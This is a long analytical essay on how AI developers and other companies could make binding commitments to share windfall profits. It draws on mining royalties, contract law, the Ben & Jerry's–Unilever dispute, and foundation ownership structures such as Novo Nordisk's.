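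In-kind payment is attractive when the recipient needs what the company makes. A university laboratory that would otherwise rent computing may value it at nearly the full price. But a company might spend $30 million to supply a rural clinic with AI services from spare capacity, at a list price of $100 million, and the clinic might have preferred $20 million in cash to hire nurses. Letting the recipient choose cash instead, at a price set in the contract, would reveal how much the services are worth to it. Prices for AI services also change quickly, so a promise of a fixed number of computing hours could lose most of its value within a few years.

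### Royalties and profit shares in mining

Landowners, governments and mining companies have long chosen between revenue and profit as the base for payments. A royalty is usually a percentage of the value of what a mine sells, while a profit share is a percentage of what remains after costs.

Suppose a mine sells $1 billion of metal a year and has costs of $700 million. A 5% royalty pays $50 million and a 20% profit share pays $60 million. If the metal price falls by 30%, the royalty pays $35 million and the profit share pays nothing. If the price rises by 50%, the royalty pays $75 million and the profit share pays $160 million.

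The Red Dog zinc mine in Alaska has used both. Under a 1982 agreement, NANA, a corporation owned by the region's Iñupiat people, received 4.5% of the mine's sales after smelting and transport costs while the operator (now Teck) recovered its investment. The mine opened in 1989, and NANA switched to a share of the net proceeds only in 2007. That share began at 25% and rises by five percentage points every five years, to a maximum of 50%. It reached 40% in 2022. With only a profit share on these terms, NANA would have received nothing for about 18 years.

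Zambia's experience shows the danger of relying too heavily on royalties. In 2014 its finance minister complained that only two mining companies were paying tax on their profits, because most said they had none. From January 2015, the government scrapped the profit tax on mining and raised the royalty from 6% to 8% for underground mines and 20% for open pits. In response, Barrick Gold said it would suspend its Lumwana copper mine. Within months, the government brought back the profit tax and cut the top royalty to 9%.

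A falling copper price also contributed to the dispute. Still, a 20% royalty would take the entire profit of a mine with a 20% profit margin, and a less profitable mine would lose money by staying open. Red Dog's sequence seems better suited to a business with large upfront costs, since the low royalty provides some early income and the profit share collects much more once the investment has paid off.

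### Closing the gaps in a profit rule

A company can reduce a profit-based payment without earning less, most simply by booking the profit elsewhere. In 2020 Zambia's Supreme Court upheld a tax assessment against Mopani Copper Mines, which had sold copper to its owner, Glencore, for less than an independent buyer would have paid. A contract that bound only Mopani would not have covered the profit that these sales shifted to Glencore.

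O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and add together the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. The parent could then not reduce what it owes by moving money within the group, or stay below the threshold by dividing its profits among subsidiaries.

Paying out the profits as dividends doesn't help the company much either. American companies can pay dividends only out of a surplus that takes account of their debts, and a payment due under a binding clause is a debt. The researchers acknowledge that this protection disappears if the commitment isn't legally binding when the payment is due.

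They are also not very worried about a company selling its AI business to a buyer that hasn't signed the clause. The sale price would count as profit, so the company would owe a share of it under the clause, and shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid. This reasoning works best if the windfall is already visible at the time of the sale. Years earlier, a buyer would be paying for a small chance of enormous profits, and the price might not reach the lowest threshold. The contract should therefore forbid the sale of important AI assets unless the buyer takes on the same commitment.

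A spin-off is more troublesome. The company earning $3 trillion could split into three independent companies earning $1 trillion each and give its shareholders stock in all of them. Each would owe $8.72 billion, so the total bill would drop from $356 billion to $26 billion. The argument about sale prices fails because nobody pays a price, and American accounting rules generally record such a split without any gain. A rule about subsidiaries wouldn't apply either, since the new companies would not share a parent.

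One solution is to require every spun-off company to sign, and to divide the original thresholds among them. If each of the three companies had thresholds a third as high, together they would owe what the single company owed. This is easier to run than a rule that adds up their profits, because the companies have become rivals and may not want to show each other their accounts.

Careful drafting can't anticipate everything, so O'Keefe and colleagues point to general legal duties, such as the duty to perform a contract in good faith, as a further defence. That defence is weakest against spending that also makes business sense.

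### When computing costs absorb the profit

AI developers have a reason to spend heavily on computing power, because more of it can make their next model better. A company that rents computing power deducts the cost from its profit straight away. A company that buys $100 billion of chips and expects them to last five years deducts about $20 billion a year. Either company can grow very fast while honestly reporting little or no profit.

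Even before the AI boom, a company could lose money and still have a high valuation. Amazon lost $241 million in 2014, when the stock market valued it at more than $140 billion. If it had promised 10% of that year's profit, it would have owed nothing.

The table shows an imaginary AI developer over four years. One recipient has a right to 10% of each year's profit. Another receives 10% of the shares at the start, and the company then issues 5% more shares each year to raise money. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

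| Year | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Company's value | 10% of profit | Value of the recipient's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | −10 | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 65 | −5 | 600 | 0 | 57 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 109 |
| 4 | 300 | 290 | 10 | 2,000 | 1 | 173 |

After four years, the recipient with the profit share has received $1 billion, or nothing if the contract lets the company deduct its earlier losses. The other recipient owns shares worth $173 billion, even though dilution has cut its stake to 8.6%. The company would have owed nothing under the Windfall Clause in any year, because its profit never came near $128 billion.

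Part of this gap comes from timing. Investors value the company at $2 trillion because they expect large profits later, and the recipient of the profit share would get 10% of those too. But the founders and investors can sell some of their shares now, while the recipient usually has to wait. If the company keeps reinvesting for 20 years, its owners may become extremely rich long before the recipient gets much.

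Suppliers also profit from the money spent on computing. In the financial year ending in January 2026, NVIDIA's data centre business brought in $197.3 billion of the company's $215.9 billion revenue, according to Fortune. A profit-based clause signed only by AI developers could miss some of the largest profits that AI has produced so far.

A contract can limit the problem while keeping profit as the base. It could exclude some spending on expansion from the costs deducted to calculate profit, or require a payment when the company goes public or is sold. The first option invites disputes over which spending counts as expansion, because a developer needs much of its computing just to serve existing customers. A listing or sale is much easier to identify, and it is also when early investors can most easily turn their gains into cash.

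Shares follow the company's value more directly, but they are a poor source of steady income. If the imaginary company's value fell by 80%, the recipient's $173 billion would shrink to about $35 billion, and selling a large stake quickly could push the price down further. A royalty of 1% of revenue would have paid $5.3 billion in cash over the four years, including $200 million in the first year, when the company lost $10 billion. For a company like this one, a small royalty plus a transfer of shares looks better than a profit share alone. The royalty could fund work that has to continue every year, and the recipient could hold the shares until it had a good reason to sell.

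## Writing a promise that a court will enforce

A formula for sharing profits becomes legally binding only when a company puts it in a form that courts recognise and gives someone the right to sue. American and English law differ on which form is required, and courts in both countries have trouble valuing a payment that may not fall due for decades, if ever.

### Why a press release usually binds nobody

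A company that says it "aims" or "intends" to share its gains has only described a plan. Even if it uses the word "promise", it has usually made the promise to nobody in particular, and the people who would benefit have given nothing in return.

A company can create a contract through a public announcement if it asks readers to do something. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a manufacturer had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its smoke ball as directed and still caught influenza. An English court made it pay a woman who did. An AI company that pledges to benefit humanity doesn't ask anyone to do anything, so nobody can accept the pledge in this way.

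An ordinary contract needs consideration, which is whatever one side gives or promises in exchange for the other's promise. Courts rarely ask whether the exchange was fair. In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927), Mary Yates Johnston promised the college $5,000 after her death, paid $1,000 of it early, and then changed her mind. New York's highest court reasoned that the college accepted a duty to set up a memorial fund in her name when it took the $1,000, and that this duty was enough consideration to make her estate liable for the rest.

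### Charitable pledges in American courts

A charity that gave nothing in return for a pledge can argue that it relied on the pledge, a claim known as promissory estoppel. The best-known version of the rule is section 90(1) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It makes a promise binding if the person who made it should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. A university that starts a building because a company pledged the money has a good case, but the court can limit the remedy, perhaps to what the university has already spent.

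Reliance is not much help with a payment that might arrive in 15 years, because a sensible recipient won't have spent anything in expectation of it. Subsection (2) would solve this, since it makes a "charitable subscription", or pledge to a charity, binding without proof that anyone acted on it. However, the *Restatement* is not law, and each state's courts decide whether to follow it.

Iowa's Supreme Court followed it in *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Company* (1974). The telephone company had written to a new college promising $15,000 in three yearly payments. The college soon failed, but the court enforced the promise. Maryland's highest court refused to take the same approach in 1979, when a Jewish charity sued a dead donor's estate for the unpaid part of a $200,000 pledge. A Massachusetts court also refused in 1989, after a dying man had promised a synagogue $25,000 and the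 congregation had budgeted the money to turn a storage room into a library. The court decided that the budget entry showed only that the congregation expected the money.

Few states have adopted subsection (2) outright, though many courts accept thin evidence of consideration or reliance when the claimant is a charity. A company that wants to be bound shouldn't rely on a judge's sympathy. It can sign a contract in which the recipient takes on real duties, such as keeping the money in a separate fund and publishing audited accounts.

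### The English deed

English law offers a simpler method, the deed. This is a written document that makes clear it is a deed and is formally signed and delivered. Two directors can sign for a company, or one director can sign in front of a witness. A promise in a deed needs neither consideration nor reliance, and the recipient has 12 years to sue instead of the usual six. Anyone named or clearly described in a deed poll, which only the promisor signs, can sue to enforce it. Most American states once gave similar force to documents under seal but have since abolished or weakened the rule.

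An English court will order a company to pay money already due under the deed, but it generally won't order the company to carry out its other promises (specific performance) for someone who gave nothing in return. Suppose a company promised by deed to sell its AI business only to a buyer that took on the same commitment, and then prepared to sell to one that hadn't. The recipient might have to settle for damages. Adding real duties for the recipient is a small change that makes specific performance possible.

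### Who can bring the case

| Who sues | What they must show | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation that signed the contract | The company broke it | That organisation |
| An outsider whom the parties meant to benefit | The parties intended the outsider to have rights | The outsider |
| A state attorney general | Someone misused or neglected a charity's assets | The charity |
| Shareholders | A false statement misled them when they traded | The shareholders |
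| A securities regulator | The company misled investors | The government or investors |

The organisation that signed the agreement with the company has the most reliable claim to enforce it. In O'Keefe and colleagues' Windfall Clause proposal, that organisation is the "distributor", which would receive the money and pass it on.

Third parties have more difficulty enforcing a contract than the parties who made it. Delaware courts let a third party sue if the contracting parties intended to benefit it, the benefit was a gift or settled an existing obligation, and the benefit was a material part of their purpose in making the contract. Since 1999, English law has let contracting parties give a third party rights by naming it or a class it belongs to. Under either law, the safest approach is to name the third party and list the terms it can enforce.

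A related problem is whose loss the damages cover. When Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter in 2022, the merger agreement allowed damages to include the premium Twitter's shareholders would have lost. McCormick (2023), in *Luigi Crispo v. Elon R. Musk*, reasoned that Twitter could not collect that premium for itself, because the buyer would have paid it to the shareholders. Delaware's legislature changed the rule for mergers in 2024. A court could still apply the same reasoning to a distributor that merely passes money along, so the contract should make the payment a debt to the distributor itself.

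An attorney general can protect a charity's money and its enforceable claims to money. If a foundation's trustees neglected a good claim against the company, the attorney general could press them to pursue it. But this power doesn't make a loose pledge legally binding.

Securities law protects investors. Shareholders who sue over a pledge must usually prove that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, that the statement mattered to investors, and that it cost them money. A company that meant its promise and later changed its mind has not necessarily lied. Securities law is therefore more useful against a company that falsely reports having paid than against one that decides to stop paying.

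### Whether directors may sign

Directors manage a business for its shareholders, who may ask a court to block a promise that gives too much away. In *A.P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow* (1953), some shareholders objected to a New Jersey manufacturer's $1,500 gift to Princeton University. The state's Supreme Court upheld the gift. It accepted that companies benefit from strong universities, and noted that the sum was modest and that the directors had not favoured a pet charity for personal reasons. State statutes now expressly allow corporate giving.

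The size of the gift can still be a problem. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware court asked whether a company's gift was reasonable and used the federal limit on tax deductions as a guide. That limit is now 10% of taxable income. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates, a company would owe 10% of its pre-tax profit once that profit reached about $2.4 trillion a year. By this rough test, the clause looks lawful for any existing company, though it could become harder to defend at the profits it was designed for.

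The business judgment rule also protects directors. Under this rule, courts don't second-guess decisions that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the clause is permissible because its expected cost is low. Signing may also improve the company's relations with its employees, customers and governments.

This argument was stronger in 2020, before the profits of several technology companies passed the clause's lowest threshold. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will make $3 trillion a year in profit, starting in ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected cost of the first year's payment is about $14 billion in today's money. If profits stayed that high for ten years, the expected cost of all ten payments would be about $93 billion, compared with $649 million in the 2019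 example. The board could still approve the promise, but it could not call the cost trivial.

A board defending a benefit-sharing contract would need to show what the company gets in return. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), craigslist's directors defended an anti-takeover measure as a way to protect the site's community-service culture. A Delaware court rejected that defence because they had not tied the culture to value for shareholders. A board that signs a large benefit-sharing contract should therefore get an independent estimate of the cost, record its business reasons, and have any director who also runs the recipient abstain from the vote. Approval by well-informed shareholders would make the contract even harder to challenge.

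Courts judge directors on what they knew when they decided, so a board that signs early has a stronger defence if the promise later turns out to be very expensive. This defence weakens with each year that a company waits while its profits rise.

### What a court would award

If a payment is already due, the contract fixes the amount and the court can order the company to pay it. Enforcement is harder if the company breaks the promise before any payment is due. For example, it might sell its AI business years before any windfall to a buyer that has not signed the contract, or announce that it will never pay. In New York, a party that has nothing left to do under a contract generally can't sue over a future payment until it falls due, and by then the money may be gone.

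If the recipient can sue earlier, the judge has to value a chance. English courts will do this. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman who had been one of 50 finalists for 12 acting jobs received £100 because the organiser had not given her a fair opportunity to compete. But a court will award nothing for a loss it considers speculative. In New York, lost profits must be proved with reasonable certainty. In *Kenford v. County of Erie* (1986), a county had broken a contract to build a domed stadium that a company might have managed for 20 years. Despite extensive expert evidence, the state's highest court refused to award the company's lost profits because the estimate rested on too many assumptions.

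A company might promise to pay $356 billion if it earned $3 trillion in some future year. If the chance of that is 10%, the promise is worth $35.6 billion before discounting for the wait. A judge who thinks the chance is 1% might award $3.6 billion, and one who thinks the idea is fanciful would award nothing. If the company expects a 60% chance of losing in court and an award of $3.6 billion if it loses, breaking the promise has an expected cost of only about $2.1 billion plus legal fees. Economists call this an efficient breach, since contract damages compensate the other party and rarely punish the one that defaulted.

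Recent AI profits should make judges slower to dismiss a windfall as fantasy. Directors can protect themselves by arguing that the promise was cheap because a windfall was almost impossible. But if the board's minutes record that argument, the company's lawyers can use them years later to argue that recipients are owed only tiny damages.

### Repairing the remedy

One solution is expert determination, in which the parties agree to accept a panel of specialists' valuation of the loss as final. English courts seldom overturn such a valuation unless the experts acted fraudulently or answered the wrong question. A company will probably want sceptics on the panel, though, and even impartial experts disagree widely about AI. If one panel estimated a 1% chance of a windfall and another estimated 10%, the second would award ten times as much.

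The parties could also agree in the contract on a basis for valuation. The contract could record that both regard a windfall as a real possibility, and that any damages will assume a 5% chance of one. The company would then find it hard to argue otherwise in court. But a judge might see this as a disguised penalty, particularly if the recipient had given little in return for the promise and was asking for billions.

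Agreed damages, a sum the contract sets in advance, face the same objection. English courts won't enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the recipient's legitimate interest, and American courts generally ask whether it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove. A flat charge of $50 billion for any breach would be vulnerable to challenge. It seems safer to charge 10% of the sale price if the company sells its AI business without binding the buyer to the promise, because that charge rises with the recipient's loss.

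The recipient could also take security, a claim on particular property if the company defaults. This might be cash held in escrow by a neutral third party, or a charge over patents or shares in subsidiaries. Security can also remain attached to the property if the company sells it. However, lenders will want the same collateral, and no company can set aside $356 billion for something that may never happen. Securing a much smaller amount, enough to pay for a long lawsuit, is more realistic and would prevent the company from winning because the recipient had run out of money.

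The contract can also state that damages would be inadequate and that the parties want courts to order performance. Judges may give the statement some weight, but it doesn't bind them. They are also reluctant to disturb the rights of a buyer who acted in good faith.

### If the company fails or changes hands

In an insolvency, secured creditors have first claim on their collateral, and ordinary creditors share most of what remains. Suppose a failed company has $50 billion in assets and owes $30 billion to secured lenders and $40 billion to everyone else, including $10 billion to the recipient. Ignoring the costs of the insolvency, ordinary creditors would get 50 cents on the dollar, so the recipient would get $5 billion. If the recipient's payment were not yet due, an American bankruptcy judge could estimate the claim's value at close to zero, because a bankrupt company has almost no chance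 of earning the trillion-dollar profits that would trigger the payment.

A recipient that gave little for the promise may lose even its place among the ordinary creditors. American bankruptcy law lets a trustee cancel an obligation that an insolvent company took on in the two years before bankruptcy without receiving reasonably equivalent value, and state laws often cover a longer period. The exception for charitable gifts applies only to gifts by individuals. The promise is therefore safer if the parties sign while the company is clearly solvent and the recipient takes on duties of real value.

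The contract should also bind any buyer of the company's AI business, require the recipient's consent before the business is transferred, and keep the seller liable if the buyer defaults. Otherwise the decision about a transfer may fall to directors under pressure to accept the highest bid. Delaware boards selling control of a company must usually seek the best price for shareholders, although Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) describes a recent ruling that exempts public benefit corporations from this duty.

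### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's negotiated unusual protections for its social mission when the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. Most of its directors would be independent and would choose their own successors, and the board would have primary responsibility for the mission. A Unilever lawyer, Ronald Soiefer, later said that these terms were perpetual: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes his remark in a later lawsuit.

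When Ben & Jerry's and Unilever announced their merger, both said that Ben & Jerry's policy of donating 7.5% of its pre-tax profit would remain intact, according to Food Online (2000). But the merger agreement, filed as *Exhibit (2)(b)*, instead required Ben & Jerry's to give $1.1 million a year for at least ten years, adjusted for producer prices and any growth in sales volume since 1999. If prices doubled and sales volume tripled, it would owe $6.6 million a year. After ten years, the payments would continue unless the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's work ceased to be "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

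The drafters specified who could sue. Individual directors could enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors, and the Foundation could enforce a one-off gift of $5 million. Nobody outside the contracting parties could enforce the annual payments or the board's authority over the social mission. The parties needed the Foundation's signature to amend the one-off gift but not the annual payments. Unilever's side secured agreed damages of $11.9 million in case the deal collapsed because Ben & Jerry's had broken its terms.

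The Foundation says Ben & Jerry's paid out more than $68 million over about 24 years without an audit. Relations with Unilever broke down after Ben & Jerry's moved in 2021 to end its sales in the occupied West Bank. The independent directors sued Unilever in 2022. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to make payments to human rights groups and Palestinian farmers. The directors sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of censoring statements about Gaza and Donald Trump, but Unilever denied the accusation.

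*Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that Unilever audited the Foundation in April 2025 and found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls. The Foundation called the audit a pretext for cutting its funding. Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025, and retroactive nine-year term limits forced out three of Ben & Jerry's directors. By January, six of the eight board members had gone, and the two who remained had links to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

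On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The directors had argued that if only Unilever or its chosen chief executive could sue for Ben & Jerry's, Unilever would have to sue itself, and its promises would be worthless. Castel accepted that the board's authority was in tension with the limits on its power to sue, but he found that the agreement listed all of the board's powers and that suing in the company's name was not one of them (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026).

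The surviving claims closely follow the directors' written rights. The directors can challenge the new eligibility rules for board members and sue in their own names over $4.5 million in allegedly missed payments under the 2022 settlement, which they had signed. Unilever and Magnum agreed to let the payment claims proceed for now, according to Claims Journal, so the ruling did not settle whether the money is owed. Castel also replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant, so Magnum has to answer for the promises after the spin-off. The directors had wanted to keep Unilever, the original owner, in the case as well.

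The Foundation's claim to annual funding seems to be among those that failed. Unilever and Magnum had argued that the payments became discretionary after ten years. The Foundation replied that the word "discretion" does not appear in the clause, and that "reasonably acceptable" sets a standard a court can apply. The Foundation seems to have the better reading, but it could not enforce the clause without the right to sue. The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reported that the court had let the Foundation join the case, but joining did not give it a contractual right to the money.

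The dispute has continued since the ruling. In September, Magnum accused the ousted chair, Anuradha Mittal, of abusive and discriminatory behaviour (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation. Magnum had told the Foundation to leave its offices by July 15, and that month the Foundation said it would suspend operations on December 31, 2026 unless it won in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). If the drafters in 2000 had added the annual payments to the short list of terms the Foundation could enforce, it could at least have asked a judge to decide whether Unilever's objections were reasonable.

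## Placing shares and votes beyond the company's control

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation depended on yearly payments that it could not enforce. If it had instead owned a tenth of Ben & Jerry's when Unilever bought the company for about $326 million in 2000, it would have received $32.6 million. By spending 5% of that each year, it could have given away $1.6 million a year, compared with the $1.1 million in the merger agreement, and no later owner could have cut off the money.

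A company that wants to bind itself can therefore transfer ownership now instead of promising payments later. Shares carry economic rights (a part of any dividend, and of the price if someone buys the company) and voting rights (to elect directors and approve mergers or changes to the company's charter), but a company can issue shares with only one of the two. A charity with only economic rights may never receive a dividend, because the directors decide whether to declare one. A trustee with only voting rights can replace those directors but receives no money from the shares to give away.

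| Device | Economic rights | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Outright share transfer | Dividends and sale proceeds | One vote per share, unless the shares are non-voting |
| Warrant | None until the holder uses it | None until the holder uses it |
| Purpose trust | Whatever its shares carry | Whatever its shares carry, often a majority |
| Special voting share | Usually none | A veto, or the power to choose some directors |
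| Asset lock | Capped for private investors | Unchanged |

### What each device secures

An outright transfer of shares to an independent charity is the simplest arrangement, and the company can't take the shares back. The gift costs the other investors nothing if the founders give their own shares, but it shrinks everyone's stake a little if the company issues new ones. The transfer achieves less than it seems to if the company's executives sit on the charity's board, because they then control both the company and the charity.

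A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price, usually before a set date. A charity with a warrant for 10 million shares at $100 each would gain $9 billion if the share price reached $1,000, and nothing if it stayed below $100. A company can also set the price near zero and make the right depend on a condition, such as a market value above $5 trillion. Warrants suit owners who are willing to share a windfall but not their present wealth. The OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant alongside its shares. A charity has no vote and receives no dividends from a warrant until it uses it. In the meantime, the company could pay out most of its value to existing shareholders, or sell itself before the condition is met, so the terms need to adjust for both.

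A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim and, unlike an ordinary trust, has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that most American states now allow such trusts, and that the person who sets one up must name someone to enforce it or leave a court to do so. The trust can keep a company's votes together for generations, since it has no heirs who might want to sell. Its weakness is the choice of enforcer. If only the company and its shareholders can sue, as the chapter points out about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, they probably won't object to trustees who allow a careless but profitable strategy. A charity that stands to receive money from the company would have a better reason to act.

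A special voting share gives its holder a veto over particular decisions. When the news agency Reuters listed on the stock market in 1984, it gave one such share to a company run by independent trustees, who could outvote everyone else to stop any person from taking control. Nobody was supposed to own 15% or more, but in 2008 the trustees allowed the Thomson family's holding company to take about 53% of the merged Thomson Reuters. They may well have been right that the merger was good for Reuters, but a veto protects a mission only while its holder wants to use it. The veto also doesn't give anyone a share of the profits.

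An asset lock limits what owners can take out of a company. The United Kingdom created the community interest company in 2005 for businesses that serve a community. Such a company can't transfer assets for less than they are worth, except to another body with an asset lock or for the community's benefit. Dividends to private investors can't exceed 35% of distributable profits. If the company closes, shareholders get back what they paid for their shares, and any surplus goes to another body with an asset lock. The shareholders can't vote to turn it into an ordinary company, and a public regulator can remove its directors.

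A community interest company with £10 million in distributable profits could pay private investors at most £3.5 million. It could spend the other £6.5 million on expansion or higher salaries instead of giving it away. The cap also makes it hard to raise money from investors who expect large returns, so the form is a poor fit for a company that needs billions of pounds for computing.

### Public benefit corporations

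Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a status that does not itself require benefit-sharing. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, a PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

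The intended beneficiaries can't enforce this duty. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares between them when they file. In a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. If a private PBC were worth $500 billion, the shareholders suing it would need $10 billion of shares. If it listed at the same value, they would need only 0.0004% of the company. A charity with enough shares could sue as a shareholder, which is another reason to give it shares.

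Such a case would be hard to win. Directors satisfy their duties if a decision is informed, free of personal interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest does not act in bad faith by failing to strike the balance, so the company can usually protect that director from paying damages.

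At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, and assesses the results. The statement must include objective facts, but the company doesn't have to publish it or have an outsider check it unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require that.

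Shareholders can also end the status if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares approve it. The threshold was two-thirds until Delaware lowered it in 2020, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). A company can make the change harder by writing a higher threshold into its certificate or by giving a special voting share a veto.

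None of these rules requires a PBC to distribute anything. Suppose a drug company's stated public benefit is better treatment of diabetes, and it earns $10 billion selling insulin. It could pay all of that to shareholders and argue that the insulin was the public benefit. A court would have no basis for ordering a payment to a charity, because the statute specifies no amount, recipient or date.

PBC status mainly gives directors permission, including permission to turn down the highest bid for the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), says that Twitter's directors, who lacked this freedom, would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they had thought him a bad owner for a public forum. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, some scholars consider the protection PBC status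 gives directors nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects the directors of ordinary companies. There is also little experience to go on, because the listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software company Veeva, are much smaller than the leading AI developers.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

Foundations control many companies in northern Europe, including Carlsberg, Bosch and one of the largest examples, the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. At the end of 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation owned 28.1% of the company's shares but had 77.3% of the votes, according to the *Annual Results 2025* of Novo Holdings, the wholly owned company that manages the foundation's assets. Novo Holdings holds unlisted A shares that each carry ten times the votes of an ordinary share. The foundation's articles require it to keep a majority of the votes, according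 to its *Ownership* page, so outsiders can't buy control and the foundation can't sell it.

The arrangement produces a lot of money for the public. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* records 10.9 billion Danish kroner (DKK) in new grants, mostly for science, health and social causes. Many grants run for several years, so the foundation paid out less than that, DKK 7.7 billion, or about $1.2 billion. That equals 7.5% of Novo Nordisk's profit after tax, whereas American companies give about 1% of their profit before tax. The comparison somewhat overstates how much of Novo Nordisk's profit goes to grants, because about half of Novo Holdings' results over the past decade came from other investments.

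Those other investments help when the main company struggles. Novo Holdings' total assets fell by 34% in 2025, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price dropped, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled*. The foundation still increased its grants and expected to award about DKK 11.9 billion in 2026.

The foundation has shown that it will use its votes. In 2025 it wanted to replace more of Novo Nordisk's directors than the board did. The board's chair and independent directors stepped down, and in November the foundation elected its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board. BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025) reports that some investors protested. They could not outvote the foundation, even though outsiders owned almost 72% of the shares.

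The foundation says its policy is to support chairs who are independent of it. In its annual report, it acknowledges that Sørensen's two roles break the group's governance principles and says he will stay for no more than two to three years. His task is to restore the company's growth and find a successor. The foundation's articles require it to keep control, but it could set aside its own principles about how to use that control. It also intervened for commercial reasons. A foundation that depends on a company's profits has a strong interest in them, so its presence doesn't mean that the company will put social goals first.

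### Limits on American foundations

An American private foundation, a charity usually funded by one family or company, could not copy this arrangement. Under the rules in the US Internal Revenue Service's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, the foundation and its "disqualified persons" can together hold only 20% of a company's voting stock. Disqualified persons include the foundation's managers, major donors and their close relatives. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people have effective control of the company. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes a tax of 10% of the excess, and then 200% if it still doesn't sell the excess. Congress adopted the rules in 1969 to make it harder for people to keep control of a business by giving it to their own foundation.

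A foundation given more shares than the limit allows normally has five years to sell the excess. Since 2018 a foundation has been able to keep a company it owns outright, provided the company runs independently and gives it all the profits, but this doesn't help a business with outside investors. Non-voting shares are more promising. Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 201737003* summarises a 2017 IRS ruling that a foundation's non-voting shares and its unused option to buy voting shares did not count towards its percentage of the votes. Such a ruling protects only the taxpayer who asked for it. If the founders and other disqualified persons together hold more than 20% of the votes, the foundation generally can't rely on the rule that permits non-voting stock.

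American law also requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of the market value of their investments each year. A foundation that misses the target pays a tax of 30% on the shortfall, and another 100% if it doesn't make up the difference within 90 days of being notified, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. A foundation with $10 billion in shares that pay no dividend must therefore find about $500 million a year. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, it would have 36% of its original shares left after 20 years.

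The same rule would require the Danish foundation to pay out almost DKK 35 billion, which is 5% of the DKK 694 billion that Novo Holdings managed at the end of 2025 and about four and a half times what the foundation paid out. Denmark's approach lets the foundation keep control of the company and accumulate wealth, while the American rule gets money to charities sooner and gradually breaks up the stake. People who want a company's gains to reach the public within their lifetimes may prefer the American rule.

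Patagonia's owners avoided both limits in 2022. Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor clothing company, and his family gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust. They gave the other 98%, which had no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights environmental damage. Holdfast is a social welfare organisation, so the rules for private foundations don't apply to it. The company was worth about $3 billion and expected to pay Holdfast around $100 million a year, depending on profits. Holdfast can't force the company to pay a dividend, and the family still helps choose who runs the trust.

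### How foundation-owned companies perform

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies in Denmark survive for more than 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. Part of the gap arises because founders usually donate companies that have already succeeded. After accounting for size and profitability, the study found that foundation-owned companies were still less likely than others to close or be sold. The difference from family-owned companies was not statistically significant, so companies may last longer because they have a committed owner, whether a foundation or a family.

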